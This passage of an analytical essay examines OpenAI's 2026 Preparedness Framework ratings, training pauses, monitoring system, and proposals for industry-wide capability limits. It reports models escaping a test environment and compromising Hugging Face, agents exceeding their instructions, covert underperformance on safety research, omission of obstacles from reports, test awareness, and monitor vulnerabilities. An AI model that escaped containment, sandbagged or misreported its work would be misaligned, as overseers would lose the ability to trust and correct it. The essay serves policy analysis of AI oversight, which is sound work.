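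Three days after it published this card, OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, a system that could do some multi-day research tasks. It was therefore releasing a leading model that it did not rate High at about the time it had the intern, and within weeks of its researchers using three agent-workdays per human workday. Having the intern is compatible with not rating the model High, because the High rating depends on how much a model helps every researcher, while the intern goal depends on what a system can do. But this means that neither the intern goal nor the agent hours can substitute for the framework's thresholds.

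### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and rated it High in self-improvement. The accompanying model, GPT-6.2 Sol, was below High. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach this level, in a launch post quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. All its earlier public models were therefore below High, including GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks before. The wording does not rule out that a model OpenAI used only internally reached High earlier.

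OpenAI said the two new models have its strongest safeguards yet, and that it had also strengthened its internal protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour. It is hard to know how much of this followed from the self-improvement rating, since both models are also rated Critical in cybersecurity, which requires safeguards during development anyway.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model was High. Mowshowitz thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value, but did not expect them to be enough when they mattered most.

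OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests aimed at the Critical level in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has a group of tests for High and some additional assessments for information, but no group for Critical. OpenAI may think Critical is still too far away to need its own tests. But GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold and a successor was above it less than three months later, and good tests of research judgement would take time to develop.

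Some of OpenAI's other findings make the ratings harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and it could do harder tasks without writing out the reasoning that monitors rely on. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is a problem in a research assistant whose reports help people decide which experiments to scale up. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to do so. These findings don't show that either model held back on the self-improvement tests, but they make a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be. GPT-6.2 Astra did, however, rarely evade monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning.

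### Would an automated AI researcher be Critical?

If OpenAI meets its March 2028 goal, it will have a system that does AI research with much less human direction than the intern needs. It isn't obvious whether that system would be a superhuman research-scientist agent, which is the leading indicator for Critical.

The main reason to think OpenAI's planned AI researcher would reach the framework's Critical level is that AI abilities are so uneven. Models already write code much faster than people and can draw on far more of the scientific literature, and OpenAI can run many copies at once. They are weaker at judgement, such as knowing which idea to pursue or when to give up on one. By the time a model's judgement was good enough for OpenAI to call it an AI researcher, its other abilities would probably be well beyond any person's, so the model as a whole would be superhuman even if its judgement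 was only ordinary. OpenAI also wants the system to enable "iterative improvements", which sounds a lot like the recursive self-improvement that the framework uses to describe Critical.

On the other hand, OpenAI's stated aim is a researcher that "can work under human supervision", which does not require it to be better than a good human scientist. It might run whole projects competently while people still chose the projects and caught its more serious mistakes. OpenAI could reasonably call such a system an automated AI researcher and rate it High.

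The model's rating depends largely on why people are supervising it. If it would go wrong without them, it falls short of a research scientist. But if it could do the work alone and people watch over it as a precaution, the supervision shouldn't lower the rating, because version 2's ratings don't take safeguards into account. The two arrangements might look identical from outside OpenAI.

Meeting the goal would not automatically make a model Critical, but it would probably bring OpenAI too close to that threshold to rule it out confidently. OpenAI took precautions in cybersecurity when it was similarly unsure, and the framework's requirement for extra safeguards also applies when a model is forecast to reach Critical. A goal isn't quite a forecast, especially one that Altman said OpenAI might miss entirely. Still, if OpenAI believes it is making strong progress, it should be working out what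 safeguards a Critical self-improving model would need well before March 2028.

### Automating alignment research

OpenAI gives several reasons for pursuing automated research, including cheaper AI and benefits to human welfare. The reason most relevant to safety is that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. If agents speed up research into making models more capable while alignment researchers work at the same pace as before, alignment will fall further and further behind. Automating alignment research as well may be the only way to keep up. OpenAI also hopes that capable, aligned systems could protect critical infrastructure and defend people against dangerous AI agents.

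OpenAI wrote that these reasons do not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with aligned models. It also said it could not assume that alignment would keep pace with capabilities.

Automation may help capabilities research more than safety research. If an agent says it has found a faster way to train a model, people can time it, which is roughly what the NanoGPT test does. There is no similarly simple test for whether a new method keeps models honest when nobody is checking. People would have to examine the argument and the experiments themselves, which is slow and requires the expertise they were hoping to automate.

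The agents also might not do their best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research. This is a problem for the plan because OpenAI would be relying on models whose own alignment is still in doubt to solve alignment. Researchers may also mistake an agent's poor work for a hard problem, or conclude from a failed safety experiment that the idea was bad and drop it.

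The finding concerns some safety research and does not show that automated alignment work is hopeless. OpenAI did discover the problem, and GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. People can also check some alignment work. In six tasks in OpenAI's debugging test, a model has to rediscover misbehaviour or flawed training environments that researchers have already found, with no hint about what to look for. OpenAI could give agents more work of this kind first and hold back the problems whose answers nobody can verify. But the problems it held back would include some of those it most needs to solve before its models reach Critical, and the covert underperformance appeared in a model that OpenAI had not even rated High.

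## Training pauses and calls for shared limits, August to December 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category, more than two and a half years after the company published its first rule about stopping development. The rating was for cybersecurity, so nobody has yet tested the matching rule for self-improvement. OpenAI had already stopped some training that summer for other reasons, and it stopped again in September.

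| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From July 20 | A service that its training runs relied on, until it had added restrictions | Agents had compromised its research infrastructure |
| Two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned RL run | It wanted stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment first |
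| From August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| About September 25 to October 1 | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

### The summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The July 20 restrictions sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning because teams had to rebuild their work around them.

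OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause on August 18 and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It was training and testing at a smaller scale first to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more sceptical. It pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but neither was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

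The scepticism is partly fair, since the pauses OpenAI announced in August were in RL and it announced no stop to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. But OpenAI seems to have given something up. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

In that system, detectors monitor a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A misbehaving model could therefore carry on for up to an hour, a long time for an agent skilled at breaking into computers.

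### Astra's Critical rating

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training, and paused whatever did not yet meet its stricter controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

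OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

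In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added systems that detect abuse, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. When testers used prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

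OpenAI also had to protect against Astra acting without permission, and it relied on alignment training and monitoring to do so. It designed a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that this limits what its alignment results show.

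OpenAI announced the model's release on September 3, beginning with selected organisations, as The Rundown AI reported.

### Did the halt clause apply?

The clause requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, the clause never took effect, because OpenAI declared on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. Four days earlier, OpenAI had restarted the large RL run for future versions of Astra.

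This wasn't necessarily evasion, because a company that prepares well enough should never need a formal halt. OpenAI restricted Astra when it only suspected the model was Critical, earlier than the clause strictly required.

But the restrictions did not halt all work on Astra. Some training and testing already met the new controls and continued, while a significant amount of other work was still waiting on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. Continuing the work that met the August 7 controls was consistent with the framework if those controls were good enough for a Critical model. This is hard to check because OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical models.

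Cybersecurity was probably an easier case than self-improvement will be. OpenAI could see whether an attack worked, and it confirmed that Astra was Critical 25 days after first suspecting it. It has no comparable test for a model capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Many of Astra's safeguards are also meant to stop outsiders from misusing it, and these would do little about a self-improving model used mainly by OpenAI's own researchers.

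### Where the computing power went

The restrictions on Astra left OpenAI free to assign more chips to its other models. In the week after August 7, OpenAI cut the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models by a further 59.2% and raised the number assigned to other models by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the cut.

If a 17.2% rise in other models' chip use replaced 85% of what Astra-class models lost, the other models must already have been using nearly three times as many chips as Astra-class models. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total before the new restrictions and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. The data cover one week and only the RL work that OpenAI analysed, but they agree with its researchers' reports that they had found other uses for the chips.

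The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that this happened inside a company that wanted its rule to work. Nobody was trying to get around the rule, but the chips were valuable and the rule covered only one class of model.

For a cyber risk, this may be acceptable, because the danger comes from Astra's particular abilities and moving chips to a less capable model reduces it. With self-improvement, the danger is that research as a whole goes too fast for people to oversee. If OpenAI stopped developing one self-improving model and gave its chips to a successor, research might continue at nearly the same pace.

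The data don't rule out that a halt would have some effect, however. Researchers had presumably been using their chips for the work they valued most, so the replacement work was probably less valuable to them. If a halt also stopped OpenAI from using the Critical model, the company would lose its best research agent, which could matter more than the chips. Still, the July restrictions on infrastructure shared by many models seem to have reduced RL much more than the August restrictions on Astra did.

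OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what to do with computing power that new rules free up. One possibility is to reserve it for safety research. OpenAI did not report how much of the replacement work in August was safety research.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused training again four weeks after restarting its large RL run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after a disclosure that some of the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. OpenAI later linked the pause to a newer incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*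 (2026).

The pause covered training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. It seems to have covered their use inside the company too, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists internal use among the activities that resumed on October 1. The pause therefore lasted about six days, though OpenAI did not announce its end until October 23.

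Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. It also disconnected the training of its most advanced models from the internet.

This pause was broader than anything the halt clause requires, because it applied to the most capable models regardless of their ratings. Researchers would have had less worthwhile work to move their chips to. But no published threshold triggered the pause, and OpenAI ended it once the company was confident in the new safeguards. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

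The incident also casts doubt on the safeguards OpenAI introduced in August. The company had restarted its large run only after introducing new security requirements, and its new controls were supposed to keep risky work isolated from the internet, but a model got through within weeks. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

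### Pachocki's case for continuing, and for slowing down

On September 6, between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist explained in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) why the company was still pursuing RSI. Based on internal results, he strongly expected that AI could keep progressing at its current speed until it reached RSI, and he worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki's main reason for pursuing RSI anyway is that OpenAI believes working towards it is the only way to stay at the frontier of AI research. The company puts less effort into mathematics than it could, because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. But Pachocki added that he was not recommending that the whole field greatly speed up its research, especially in the short term.

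Pachocki thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was defence. He expected people to need capable, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, protect against hostile agents in real time and invent new protections, perhaps including some against engineered diseases. He thought there was only a short time to use the best available models to strengthen important computer systems.

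This is a good argument for using existing models to fix security flaws. It is a weaker argument for training smarter ones, because every developer can make it, and each new model then becomes one of the dangers the next must defend against. Pachocki seems to have recognised this, since he warned that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The most worrying part of the essay concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI has tried to reward models for their results without grading this reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki wrote that the method was becoming less reliable, for several reasons:

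- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning out.

According to its system card, Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for the halt clause because OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its safeguards when it released Astra. A model capable of RSI would presumably be even harder to monitor, and it would need stronger safeguards. Pachocki thought the problems might be solvable, for example by training monitors that also read a model's internal activity. OpenAI's newer system already does some of this.

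He concluded that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, which are standards a developer must meet before continuing. He wanted policies like the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated bars that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

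This is a stronger call to slow down than anything in OpenAI's 2023 essays. But Pachocki didn't say what would count as maximum speed or when a slowdown would be needed, and OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run nine days before he published the essay. In a report published the same day, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work whenever continuing posed an unacceptable risk, and wrote that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI.

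### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI. The difficulty was comparing models from different companies. On November 22, Pachocki proposed a measure for doing so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Models are pretrained to reduce this same quantity. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, and its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 using natural logarithms.

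OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity can't go below 1. If they use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to at least 45%. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%, but he didn't know what those abilities would be.

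He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Perplexity could be the unit of measurement missing from the founders' 2023 proposal to limit the growth of AI capability. A limit based on perplexity would probably capture improvements in training methods, which a limit on chips would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for use alongside other measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing the scores against its own interests.

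One problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 100. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, the first model scores 0.80 per token, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have passed the level where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters rather than tokens would give both models the same score.

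A harder problem is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining. RL, which OpenAI paused in the summer, can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while training a model to do AI research by itself. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover this, but he did not specify them.

### The November principles

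On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the proposal into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

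Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

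That seems too harsh. A limit that moves can still hold a company back, as long as someone else decides when it moves. The second principle also roughly extends the structure of the halt clause to the whole industry, and it calls for developers to demonstrate their safeguards, not just specify them. But Downes is right that the proposal does not yet limit anyone, because it has no number or enforcer.

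The two principles also did not settle what OpenAI would do if its rivals refused to join. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious companies from being left behind, and wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Altman had also said at a Salesforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible only if OpenAI is willing to keep accepting that competitive disadvantage alone.

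### The planned revision of the framework

In August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to combine the safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. The promise did not mention the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, and it was still using the High level for self-improvement when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The definition of Critical therefore still appears to be the one from April 2025, which covers a superhuman research agent and a fivefold speedup in progress sustained for several months.
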